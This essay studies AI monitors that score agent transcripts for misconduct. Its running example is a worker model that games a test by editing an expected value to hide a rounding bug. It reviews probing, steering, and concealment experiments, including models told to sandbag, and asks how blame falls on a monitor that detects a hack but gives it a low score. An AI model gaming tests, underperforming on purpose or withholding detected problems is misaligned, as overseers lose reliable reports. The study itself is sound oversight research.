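| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.623 | 0.057 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.540 | 0.024 |
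| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.622 | 0.058 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.563 | 0.012 |

The Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of benchmarks and d is the difference between a benchmark's two ranks. RewardBench 2, for example, has the highest surface-confound score but the second-highest gain, so its d is −1. The squared differences in the table add up to 8, which gives ρ = 1 − 48/504, or about 0.90. The correlation stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when Mukherjee and Sitaram left out any one benchmark.

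The researchers interpret the score as a sign of where surface features mislead the judge. But a probe that detected only length would produce a similar pattern, because it too would do best where length predicts the label. On both LLMBar and RewardBench 2, the length classifier was more accurate than the researchers' probe. The evidence that probes recover more than length comes from the experiment that removed surface features, not from the correlation.

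Averaging verdicts over both orders achieves much of the gain without a probe. The probe improved on those averaged verdicts by 0.30 on LLMBar and 0.16 on RewardBench 2, but by at most 0.05 on the other six benchmarks.

A probe can also flag verdicts that are likely to be wrong. The distance of its output from 0.5 measures its confidence, so people can review the least confident cases and accept the rest. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared this with the judge's own confidence, measured by how strongly the judge favoured one answer over the other. They summarised the accuracy of the accepted cases over all possible cut-offs. On LLMBar, the result was 0.82 with the probe's confidence and 0.43 with the judge's. On RewardBench 2, the figures were 0.92 and 0.74. The judge's own confidence worked slightly better on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF.

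A probe could be useful even if nobody knew whether the monitor had used the information the probe detects. A transcript with a monitor score of 0.2 could be sent to a person because its probe score was high. But the probe would need to be trained on labelled transcripts similar to those it will be used on. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that probes worked on a new benchmark only with new labels or training on several datasets, and that one trained on LLMBar did badly on RewardBench 2.

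### Scoring one item at a time

Most of these results come from judges that compare two answers, but many monitors score a single transcript against written instructions. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested a similar format, in which judges scored each answer against a rubric, on Samiksha and Pariksha, two datasets of answers in Indian languages. They predicted that reading the activations would give no advantage, because a judge that sees only one answer cannot favour the longer of two answers or the one placed first.

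The result matched the prediction. On Samiksha, the correlation with human scores was −0.006 for the judges' own scores and 0.017 for the probes. On Pariksha, it was 0.013 for the judges and −0.053 for the probes.

However, the judges' scores were unrelated to the human ones, so the test cannot show whether a judge that is generally good at a task has useful information in its activations when it makes a mistake. These judges may not have had the relevant information. The human scores may also have been too noisy, or 80 scored answers per dataset may have been too few.

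There is also evidence that internal information can help when a model scores one item at a time. Mukherjee and Sitaram cite work by Lai and colleagues, who improved scores for single answers by combining information from several layers. The monitors that Shiromani and Richter probed also received one transcript at a time. The gains on LLMBar are therefore a poor guide to how much a probe would help a monitor. But a monitor that scores one item at a time may still have a gap between its internal signal and its verdict.

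The requested output format may cause a gap between the internal signal and the verdict. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) give the example of two sentences describing a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma-3-12B rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked to classify the same pair as similar or dissimilar.

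Feldhus and colleagues traced which components influenced the output of five open-weight models. The models judged grammar, logical entailment, similarity, answer quality and customer reviews, once with a rating and once with a label such as yes or no. Feldhus and colleagues call the components that influenced the output in both formats the Latent Evaluator. They also found components specific to each format that turn the Latent Evaluator's result into a rating or label.

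Disabling the Latent Evaluator destroyed the models' ability to rate. In four of the five models, disabling it harmed factual knowledge less than disabling a random set of components of the same size, with one exception among the tests. The shared part therefore seems fairly specific to judging.

In a transfer test, the researchers recorded the Latent Evaluator's activations while a model gave a top rating, then inserted them into a run where the same model would normally answer "no". In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed to the positive label in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. Across the other four models, it changed in more than half of cases for only two of the 19 reported combinations of model and task.

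Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the format-specific components, because smaller interventions on the Latent Evaluator still changed the output. They acknowledge that its activations might also depend on the format. If their explanation holds for monitors, the monitor in the rounding-bug case might register the hack clearly but fail to convert that judgement into a 0-to-1 score. It might then flag the same transcript if asked for a yes-or-no answer. But the transfer test shows only that an inserted judgement can affect the output, and none of the five tasks involved misconduct.

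Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, steered judges that score a single answer from 1 to 10. They changed only how an answer was presented, for example by adding a note that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. In Llama-3.1-8B, negative notes like this lowered the average score by 1.56 points. They found a direction associated with the bias by comparing activations with and without the note.

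Adding this direction to the activations for a neutral answer reproduced the lower scores, and subtracting it from the activations for a biased answer brought scores back close to normal. Random directions of the same size shifted scores by at most about a tenth as much. Directions for other types of bias had about half the effect of the correct one or less, so the result depended partly on the specific bias. Xu and colleagues conclude that the direction is sufficient to change the score, but they do not claim that the bias normally works through it. An experiment on monitors can still follow the same method.

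### A proposed test for monitors

The test would need a direction that distinguishes transcripts with a problem from clean ones. This direction must not just predict a high suspicion score, because removing it would then lower the score whether or not the monitor had detected a problem.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that a probe can easily confuse the truth with the answer a model is expected to give. In one experiment, a model learned to report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On the ally trials, the true number and the expected answer were always the same. A probe trained to detect the truth on these trials alone had an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials, ranking them almost exactly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000, although it also had about twice as many training examples.

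For a monitor, the probe's training data must include hacks that the monitor missed and clean transcripts that it flagged. Otherwise "contains a problem" and "gets a high score" are the same label. Researchers should also use the same probe direction throughout the test, because Jayabahu found that retraining a probe for each condition can create large differences that disappear when the probe stays fixed.

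The experiment itself would use transcripts from tasks outside the training data and have four parts:

1. Remove the direction on hacks that the monitor flagged, and record the change in score.
2. Strengthen the direction on hacks that the monitor missed. A suitable amount is the average difference in the reading between flagged hacks and clean transcripts.
3. Make the same changes on clean transcripts.
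4. Repeat all of this with random directions. The random changes must be equally large, because an activation usually extends much less along a random direction than along one chosen by a probe.

| Outcome | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Random directions change the scores just as much | The intervention disturbs the monitor generally, and the other results are uninformative |
| Removal lowers the scores of flagged hacks, and random directions do not | The monitor's verdicts on the hacks it caught depend on this direction |
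| Removal has no effect | The verdicts do not depend on this direction, or other directions carry the same information |
| Strengthening raises scores for missed hacks much more than for clean transcripts | The signal combines with other evidence in the transcript, and may have been too weak to produce a flag |
| Strengthening raises both equally | The direction pushes up any score, which is no evidence that the monitor registered the missed hacks |
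| Removal works on flagged hacks, but strengthening does not work on missed ones | Something in the missed transcripts may block the signal, or the added amount was too small |

To test whether the monitor used the information in the rounding-bug case, researchers would also remove the direction from the run that produced the 0.2. If the score fell to 0.05, while random changes left it at 0.2, the monitor probably used the information and reported a weak concern.

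The score might instead stay at 0.2 after the direction is removed, even though the reading along it had been as high as on flagged hacks. If a new probe could no longer find the hack after the removal, the information was probably present but did not affect that verdict. Whether this would count as detecting the problem depends on the definition of detection.

The test is simplest when the monitor gives its score immediately. If the monitor writes out its reasoning first, it processes more tokens and can draw on the transcript again at each one, so a change at a single token might not last. Researchers would have to apply the change at every token. For a closed monitor, outsiders would have to run the test on a surrogate model.

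## When the evidence supports saying that the monitor detected the problem

Suppose that researchers probe the monitor in the rounding-bug case and get a high reading for the transcript it scored 0.2. To conclude that the monitor detected the hack and failed to report it, they need a chain of claims:

1. A probe on the monitor's activations separates transcripts with a problem from clean ones.
2. The monitor therefore represents the problem.
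3. It therefore recognised the problem as a problem.
4. It could therefore have reported the problem.
5. Its low score was therefore a reporting failure.

Experiments on monitors support the claim about the probe well. They provide much less support for the conclusions that follow from it.

### From a successful probe to a representation

Philosophers disagree about how much a successful probe establishes. On informational theories, one thing represents another if it carries information about it, as smoke does about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that these theories explain why probes are relevant to questions about mental representation. By this standard, the monitor represents the hack if a probe can detect the hack from the monitor's activations. But the standard is very low, since the edited line in the transcript also carries information about the hack and nobody would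 claim that the transcript recognised it.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks for more before saying that a model's activations represent a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a particular input.

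Harding accepts a successful probe as evidence of information. Use requires an intervention that makes the information harder to decode, leaves the activation otherwise unchanged, and worsens the model's performance. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the information, so the intervention has to make every plausible and successful probe less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Here h is the activation, a(h) is the altered activation, g is a probe, and H is the entropy of the probe's output, which measures its uncertainty. The entropy is 0.29 bits for an output of 0.95 and 1 bit for an output of 0.5. Lowering one probe's output from 0.95 to 0.5 is not enough if another equally good probe still detects the hack.

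The misrepresentation criterion exists because representations should help explain errors. For example, an honest fix might be flagged because the monitor's activations misrepresented it as a hack.

*Representation in large language models* rejects the misrepresentation criterion. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. This objection has some force for monitors, because a monitor asked only about data theft may encode the hidden bug without using that information for its verdict. Its activations would then not meet the use criterion for that task, even if the same information would lead to a flag under a broader prompt.

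Harding's criteria apply to components of a model, not to the model as a whole. If the activations at layer 20 met all three, researchers could say that those activations represented the hack, but it would not follow that the monitor knew about it.

A probe's AUC describes a pattern across a whole dataset, so it does not by itself show that the monitor detected the problem in a particular transcript. Harding also argues that a single activation carries information only relative to some way of decoding it. The high reading in the rounding-bug case therefore depends partly on the probe.

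### A standard for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set a standard closer to what people mean by "knew". They look for a mechanism by which a model internally marks a claim as true or false and uses that mark to produce its output. For a monitor, the claim would be that the worker cheated. A model can meet each of their four criteria to a greater or lesser degree. The table applies their criteria and Harding's to monitors.

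| Criterion | Test on a monitor | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Harding's information) | The probe is right about new transcripts | Good within one dataset |
| Coherence | The reading survives a paraphrase and reverses if the worker repairs the program instead | Partial: probes trained on unaltered hacks did fairly well on reworded ones |
| Uniformity | The same probe works for edited tests, sabotage and data theft | Weak: probes on judges often failed on a new benchmark |
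| Use (also in Harding) | Removing the signal changes the score | Some for biases in judges, but not for a monitor's detection of misconduct |
| Misrepresentation (Harding only) | A wrong internal signal leads to a wrong verdict | Not established for monitors |

Even the entry for accuracy needs a qualification, because a high AUC on missed hacks does not meet the criterion in the sense Herrmann and Levinstein intended. They would measure accuracy on questions where there is strong reason to expect the model to have true beliefs. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with remarks about rain rather than monetary policy. Missed hacks are a poor starting point because the dispute is about whether the monitor had a true belief about them.

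A probe's accuracy alone is also not enough evidence, because other properties can coincide with truth in a dataset. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes for true statements that were over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A reward-hack probe could fail in the same way if it has learned to detect edits to test files.

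### Telling an edit from a hack

The monitor's activations might encode that the expected value was edited without encoding that the edit was cheating. To distinguish the two, researchers could build transcripts in which the program always returns 20.14 and the test expects 20.15, but changing the test to expect 20.14 is right in some transcripts and wrong in others.

| Task | Worker changes the program | Worker changes the test |
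|---|---|---|
| Fix the rounding bug in the program | Honest solution | Reward hack |
| Update a test that uses an old rounding rule | Reward hack | Honest solution |

With equal numbers of each, neither the task nor the edit alone predicts a hack. A linear probe that could use only those two facts would have an AUC of exactly 0.5, because no weighted sum of them ranks the hacks above the honest solutions. A clearly higher AUC would mean that the activations also encode how the two facts combine, in this case whether the worker changed the wrong file. That is much closer to recognising a hack, but it would still not be conclusive, because a large network can compute many combinations of facts that never affect its output.

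Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) took similar precautions in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a study of logical reasoning. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether conclusions followed from their premises. Some false conclusions used almost exactly the same words as the true ones in a different order. A probe on the model still had an AUC of 0.90 on these. Across the main set of conclusions, the probe reached 0.96, while a classifier using a separate text encoder's output reached only 0.64.

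The signal was also weak in the first few layers and reached full strength around layer 16, which suggests that the model computed it step by step. Shiromani and Richter's results lack this support, because their probes did best in the earlier layers.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues posed the general form of this question in a scenario about an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A second component, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple cases where they can be sure of the answer.

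Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training, so good results would not show the developers which one they have. A direct translator puts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when someone has tampered with the camera in a way that people cannot detect, in which case the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there.

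A probe on a monitor has a similar ambiguity. It might extract the monitor's own conclusion about the transcript, or it might detect hacks itself, using whatever the activations preserve of the text. Both kinds of probe are right about hacks that the monitor recognised, but they differ on hacks that it missed. The training data still labels those as "hack", so training favours the probe that detects hacks itself. Christiano and colleagues describe a parallel effect, in which any mistake by the human labellers favours the human simulator.

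The vault scenario also gives a reason to attribute knowledge to the predictor. It correctly forecast what the tampered camera would show, and Christiano and colleagues argue that it could not have done so without information about the tampering. A miss gives no such reason, because in the rounding-bug case a monitor that never noticed anything wrong with the edited test could also have given a score of 0.2.

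### From recognition to a report

If the monitor recognised the hack, its low score was by definition a reporting failure. The monitor may still have been unable to report the hack, if the information was lost between the middle layers and the output.

Villuri and colleagues traced where this loss happened in their small model. The model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in the main test. The correct answer to half of them was "no", so its accuracy was 50%. They then measured the margin, the difference between the scores that the model's final step gives to "yes" and "no". The margin, which requires no trained probe, had an AUC of 0.89. The model's output therefore ranked most valid conclusions above the faulty ones, but every margin fell on the "yes" side of the threshold. Moving the threshold raised accuracy to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect.

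In a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC was 0.989 and the margin's was 0.980, so the probe added almost nothing. Villuri and colleagues use this comparison to distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are uninformative.

| Probe | Margin | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High AUC | High AUC | The threshold is in the wrong place | Move the threshold or change the prompt |
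| High AUC | About 0.5 | The information does not reach the output | Use the activations |
| Low AUC | Low AUC | No verdict that a linear probe can find | Nothing for internal access to recover |

They call the middle case concealment, but the term refers to a mismatch inside the model and does not imply a motive. To check that their method could also give a negative result, they asked the model where an ant would end up after a series of moves. On paths too long for the model to follow, the AUC was 0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the margin.

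A misplaced threshold cannot explain the AUC gap that Shiromani and Richter found. The margin is still worth measuring in monitors that write a number, because the probabilities behind a score can be finer-grained than the score itself. The logic experiment is much simpler than reviewing a long transcript, and a monitor may lose more of the information before it produces its output.

Some evidence suggests that recognition and reporting are separate inside models. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one set of probes for models' knowledge of whether a maths problem was solvable and another for what the models said about it. The two sets pointed in different directions. If monitors work similarly, a monitor might recognise a hack along one direction while its verdict depends mainly on another. But probes trained on different labels can also differ because they pick up different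 features of the text.

### What behaviour cannot settle

More thorough behavioural tests may not settle whether the monitor recognised the hack. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes a model by the groups of inputs that it cannot tell apart. Its output must be the same for every input in a group:

if P(s) = P(s′), then output(s) = output(s′)

A monitor that cannot distinguish an edit that hides a bug from one that corrects an outdated test must give both the same score. A more capable monitor can distinguish the two edits but might still give them the same score. If it copies the weaker monitor's output on every input, no behavioural test can distinguish the two monitors.

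Mahran concludes that no behaviour is evidence of concealment on its own, because some honest model would behave identically. To infer concealment, researchers need an additional assumption about honest monitors, such as which mistakes they would make. A real monitor may not imitate a weaker one perfectly, and a sufficiently precise test could then tell them apart. But this would show only that the two monitors differ, not that one is concealing something.

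Probes can add evidence that the monitor detected the problem, but they provide weaker evidence that it didn't. If a probe gives different readings for two transcripts, their activations must differ, but activations can also differ in ways that the probe ignores. Linear probes work best if concepts correspond to directions in the activations, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that intervention experiments support this hypothesis, but it may not hold for every concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear ones. So if a linear probe finds nothing, that doesn't prove the monitor failed to perceive the problem.

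A monitor's activations can also differ between two inputs without the monitor recognizing the problem. In Mahran's theory, a model distinguishes two inputs if it can respond to the difference in any way, including by copying. A monitor that can quote the transcript distinguishes 20.14 from 20.15, even if it does not connect the change with cheating. Mahran therefore treats the ability to distinguish inputs as necessary but not sufficient for a task.

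Adding random noise to a monitor's weights might expose a monitor that deliberately withholds its concerns. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and colleagues (2025) added such noise to models. Models instructed to underperform improved at some noise levels in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, whereas models working at their true ability got worse. The method would be less useful for a monitor with a badly worded prompt, because noise does not change the prompt.

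### The dispute over hidden knowledge

Bowkis and Africa interpret the gap between the monitor's internal signals and its stated answer as knowledge that the monitor has but does not state. Their best evidence is that the monitor's written reasoning often mentions the hack explicitly. But the monitor may work out the hack as it writes, so the reasoning shows only that it can recognise such hacks, not that it recognised them when it answered directly, without written reasoning.

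Shiromani and Richter call a probe that outperforms the monitor's verdict "a detector to validate, not yet evidence of hidden knowledge". They concede that their behavioural control cannot settle the ambiguous cases, which are the ones where the probe did better than the verdict and where "benign" may have been the right answer.

A benign verdict can be reasonable even when the transcript contains a hack. Suppose 100 transcripts all look like the rounding-bug case to a careful reader, but the worker is hiding a bug in 20 of them and correcting an outdated test in the other 80. A score of 0.2 is then appropriate for all 100. A probe trained on labelled examples might still pick out many of the 20 hacks, using some regularity in the dataset that the monitor had no reason to connect with cheating. The probe would then have a large advantage over the monitor's scores even though the monitor had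 no hidden knowledge.

Shiromani and Richter are therefore right that the gap alone does not establish hidden knowledge. Bowkis and Africa could still be right about some of the misses. Their interpretation would be more convincing if the probe clearly outperformed a text classifier and passed the test with matched tasks.

### How much a probe reading changes the odds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a high reading may reveal about a particular miss. Suppose that the monitor recognised the problem in 20% of its misses. The probe fires, meaning that its reading exceeds a set threshold, on 95% of those recognised misses. It also fires on 60% of the unrecognised ones, because they contain hacks too and the probe can detect many of them by itself. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the monitor recognised the problem, given that the probe fired:

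P(recognised | fires) = (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.67 ≈ 0.28

In 100 missed hacks, the probe would fire on 19 of the 20 that the monitor recognised and 48 of the 80 that it did not. When the probe fires, the probability that the monitor recognised the hack therefore rises only from 20% to 28%. To raise that probability to about 80%, the probe would have to fire on no more than 6% of the unrecognised hacks.

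A probe's false-alarm rate on clean transcripts can't replace the 60%, because a probe that fires on only 5% of clean transcripts could still fire on most of the hacks that the monitor failed to recognise.

If the probe did not fire, the probability that the monitor had recognised the hack would fall to 1 in 33, or about 3%. This assumes that the probe almost always fires when the monitor has recognised a hack.

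Both rates are hard to measure because nobody has a reliable list of recognised and unrecognised misses. Researchers could estimate the 95% from hacks that the monitor described in its written reasoning, and the 60% from hacks that it could not identify even after a pointed question. But the first group is probably easier to detect than typical misses, and the second is probably harder, so the probe may seem better at separating recognised from unrecognised misses than it is.

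### Checks and the conclusions they permit

1. Confirm that the transcript really contains a problem and that the monitor received the evidence. If so, it is a miss that a good enough monitor could have avoided.
2. Read any reasoning that the monitor wrote during the original run. If it identifies the hack as a hack, the monitor recognised it, and a probe is unnecessary.
3. Measure the margin between the monitor's possible answers. If it separates hacks from clean transcripts, the output already contains useful information, and a different threshold may catch some of the misses.
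4. Test a probe on new tasks. If it does better than the margin, the activations contain information about the problem that the output does not reflect. If a linear probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form that it cannot detect.
5. Train a text classifier on the same labels. If the probe does clearly better, the monitor's own processing probably made the problem easier to detect.
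6. Repeat the test with matched tasks, reworded transcripts and other kinds of misconduct. If the readings follow the misconduct and not the edit, the monitor probably represents the problem as a problem.
7. Estimate how often the probe fires on recognised and unrecognised misses. Together with a prior, these rates give a probability that the monitor recognised the problem in a particular case.
8. Remove the signal from the run that produced the miss, and compare the effect with that of random changes. If only removing the signal changes the score, the monitor probably used that information in its verdict.
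9. If the earlier checks support recognition, change the prompt, the output format or the framing, and measure the signal again. If the signal stays the same while the verdict changes, that change helps identify the cause of the reporting failure. A claim of deliberate withholding also needs evidence that the verdict depends on the consequences of raising a flag.

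## Whether an unreported detection shifts blame to the monitor

Suppose the evidence supports the claim that the monitor in the rounding-bug case detected the hidden bug and still scored the transcript 0.2. The fix goes live, and customers' bills are a cent too low. How much the monitor is to blame depends on what "blame" means, because people use the word to mean at least four things.

| Meaning of blame | Question in the rounding-bug case | Does it matter whether the monitor detected the problem? |
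|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Would a flag have kept the bad fix from going live? | No |
| Failure in an assigned role | Did the monitor do what its instructions required? | Often |
| Moral fault | Does the monitor deserve blame, as a person might? | Yes, if a model can be at fault at all |
| Choice of what to repair | What should change so that the next edited test gets a flag? | Yes |

An unreported detection does not change the monitor's causal contribution, because the score of 0.2 had the same effect whether or not the monitor had detected the bug. It can, however, change how the monitor's role is judged. If the prompt asked for the probability of misconduct, the monitor failed to follow instructions by giving 0.2 if it had registered a serious problem, but reported accurately if it had registered only a weak concern.

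A monitor that detects a problem and doesn't flag it is morally at fault only if it is the kind of thing that can deserve blame. Engineers can choose a repair whether or not anything is at fault. When they blame a threshold for a miss, they only mean that they should change the threshold.

### The argument for shifting blame

The argument that an unreported detection makes the monitor more blameworthy has four premises and a conclusion:

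1. The monitor detected the problem.
2. It had the task of reporting such problems and the means to do so.
3. A flag would have prevented the harm.
4. Failing to report a detected problem is worse than failing to detect it.
5. The monitor therefore bears more blame than a monitor that detected nothing.

The conclusion compares two monitors. It does not follow that the worker, or the people who set up the monitor, bear any less blame.

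A high probe reading is weak evidence that the monitor detected the problem. With the invented rates used earlier, it raised the probability only from 20% to 28%. A defender of the argument can reply that people often assign blame without being certain, and that a monitor's written reasoning sometimes identifies the hack explicitly. Such reasoning does show that the monitor detected the hack, but it was uncommon in the two monitors Rivera and colleagues tested.

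The premise that the monitor had both the task and the means to report the problem is false for several kinds of reporting failure. If the prompt asked only about data theft, reporting an edited test was not the monitor's task. A monitor that accurately reported a weak concern did its task, even if the concern fell below the threshold people had chosen. If the information never got from the middle layers to the output, the monitor had the task but not the means.

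A monitor that writes out its reasoning can always mention the edit there, even when it gives a low score. This second way to report helps only if someone reads the reasoning behind low scores, and in most monitoring systems people read only what gets flagged. The premise is strongest when the monitor registers a serious problem, the prompt clearly covers it, and the monitor gives a low score anyway.

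People seem to consider a party's obligation and capacity to prevent harm when they assign fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as mock jurors in cases where an AI system was involved in accidental harm, such as the loss of business data. Participants judged whether the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system had each contributed to the harm, and whether each had an obligation and the capacity to prevent it. They then divided the fault in percentages. In about 78% of their allocations, a party with more of these factors received at least as much fault as a party with fewer.

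### Whether a flag would have prevented the harm

The claim that a flag would have prevented the harm is counterfactual, but researchers can test such claims by running a task again. Canale and Soulis (2026) did this in *ReplayRCA* with AI agents that handled refunds, orders and stock for a simulated online shop. The researchers can restore the shop to its exact state before any step, replace the agent's action, and let the same agent continue on its own, repeating the continuation five times.

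An agent might also succeed on a second attempt without any help. The researchers therefore run a placebo, in which they restore the same state, repeat the agent's original action and let it continue another five times. The effect of an intervention is the difference:

effect = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

One run had failed because a required email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 models that examined the run proposed a new email with which the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original email, an effect of 80 percentage points. An intervention can also make things worse. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five times. With the original refund, it had succeeded in three of five continuations, so the effect was −60 points.

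In another part of the study, which is closer to monitoring, five models supervised 87 recorded runs step by step without knowing how each would end. Of these runs, 62 were heading for failure. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it, but it could intervene only once per run. The supervisors intervened in 59 to 62 of the 62 failing runs, which raised the success rate in those runs by 31 to 46 percentage points, depending on the supervisor.

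These figures do not apply directly to a monitor's flag. A flag usually alerts a person, who might stop the whole task and prevent more harm than replacing a single action would, or might dismiss the flag and prevent none. The agents in the study were also making honest mistakes in one simulated environment, and a single worker model produced 41 of the 62 failures. But the results show that nobody should assume a flag would have prevented the harm.

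Hindsight can also make a miss look easier to avoid than it was, because an investigator has the complete record and knows that something went wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol achieved an effect of 45 points when it had both advantages, but only 31 points when it supervised the same runs live. Of the four models tested in both roles, only GPT-6.1 Sol showed a statistically significant difference.

Researchers could use the same method to test a flag. They would return the process to the moment of the verdict, replace the 0.2 with a score above the threshold, and let everything after that continue, including the human review of flags. In the placebo runs, they would resubmit the 0.2. If the bad fix went live in 30% of repetitions with the flag and 90% with the original score, the flag would have lowered the rate by 60 percentage points. Each repetition would need different reviewers, because people would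 remember a case they had already handled.

Even a large effect would not make the missing flag the origin of the problem. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can make the run succeed, so a successful correction does not show where the failure began. In the rounding-bug case, a flag might have stopped the bad fix, but the problem still began with the worker's edit.

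### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, put numbers on how much an action contributed to an outcome and how much blame it deserves. Their degree of responsibility is:

responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

An action's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action. If the action was not a cause of the outcome, its responsibility is 0. When a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters has a responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. When the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other votes would have to change first, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that this measure matches, at least qualitatively,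 how people allocate responsibility.

The degree of blame also depends on what the agent believed before acting. It is the average responsibility over all the situations that the agent considered possible, weighted by the probability the agent gave to each:

blame = Σ responsibility(s) × Pr(s)

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. After they all fire, the marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. But each has a blame of 1/10, because each thought there was a 1/10 chance that he had the live bullets.

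The monitor in the rounding-bug case can be treated in the same way. In one possible situation, the worker is hiding a bug and a flag would stop the harm, so the responsibility for not flagging is 1. In the other, the edit is legitimate and no harm follows, so the responsibility is 0. If c is the monitor's credence, meaning the probability it gives to there being a problem, then:

blame = 1 × c + 0 × (1 − c) = c

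The monitor's blame for not flagging is 0.2 if its stated score is its credence, and 0.9 if its credence is instead a probe's reading of 0.9. The table extends the example to other arrangements, assuming the monitor knows which arrangement applies and what any other monitor will do.

| Arrangement | Responsibility for not flagging | Blame if the credence is 0.2 | Blame if the credence is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
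| One monitor, whose flag would stop the harm | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Two monitors, either flag would be enough, neither flags | 1 each | 0.2 each | 0.9 each |
| Two monitors, both flags are needed, neither flags | 1/2 each | 0.1 each | 0.45 each |
| The harm has already happened | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both monitors must flag a problem, a flag from one would have changed nothing unless the other had flagged it too. That is one other necessary change, so k is 1 and the blame halves. When either flag would have been enough, having a second monitor does not reduce the first one's responsibility.

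The worker's responsibility for the harm is 1 whenever its edit led to the harm, because repairing the program would have prevented it. The worker's responsibility does not fall when the monitor's rises. Chockler and Halpern mention a similar principle in American tort law, the law of compensation for harm, under which one wrongdoer's responsibility does not decrease just because another also caused the injury. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make the same point about moral responsibility in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, where they say it "is not a pie". Percentages of fault are different, because a larger share for one party leaves less for the others. Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors, for example, had to divide exactly 100%.

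The calculation also depends on how someone models the situation. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) presents this as an advantage, because it moves the dispute to which model describes the world better. Suppose that the monitor's credence is 0.9 and that an engineer acts on 60% of flags. If the model holds the engineer's response fixed, not flagging causes harm only in the 60% of cases where the engineer would have acted, so the blame is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the model allows the engineer's response to vary too, not flagging has a responsibility of 1/2 in the remaining 40%, so the blame is 0.9 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.72.

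### A probe reading is not a credence

The blame of 0.9 assumes that the probe's output is the monitor's credence, which is a problem for two reasons. The first is that the output depends on how common hacks were in the probe's training data. Suppose half of the training transcripts contained hacks, and nine in ten transcripts with a reading of 0.9 contained one. If only 1 in 100 real transcripts contains a hack, the odds that a real transcript with the same reading contains one are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%.

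The other problem remains even after such a correction, because the figure is still the probe's estimate and not the monitor's. An investigator who is unsure of the monitor's credence can average over the possibilities. If there is a 28% chance that the monitor recognised the hack and had a credence of 0.9, and a 72% chance that its credence was 0.2, the expected blame is 0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.2, or about 0.40.

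The measure also leaves out much of what people mean by blame. Chockler and Halpern deliberately exclude intentions and the alternatives that were available. A monitor that flagged every transcript would be useless, but it would have no blame for failing to flag. And a monitor that reports its true credence of 0.2 gets a blame of 0.2, even though people chose the threshold that kept that score from raising a flag. The degree of blame therefore cannot show whether the monitor failed in its role.

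### When ignorance is also a fault

The remaining premise is that failing to report a detected problem is worse than failing to detect it. This is plausible in simple cases, but it may depend on why the problem went undetected. A lifeguard who sees a swimmer in trouble and does nothing seems worse than one who watches carefully but cannot see the swimmer behind a wave. But one who misses the swimmer because he is asleep may be just as much at fault as the one who saw and did nothing.

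Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor did not know about the danger, the degree of blame is 0 relative to what the doctor actually believed. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented, so the doctor should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to what the doctor should have believed. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have based blame on what the agent actually believed before acting, what it should have believed, and what it believed afterwards.

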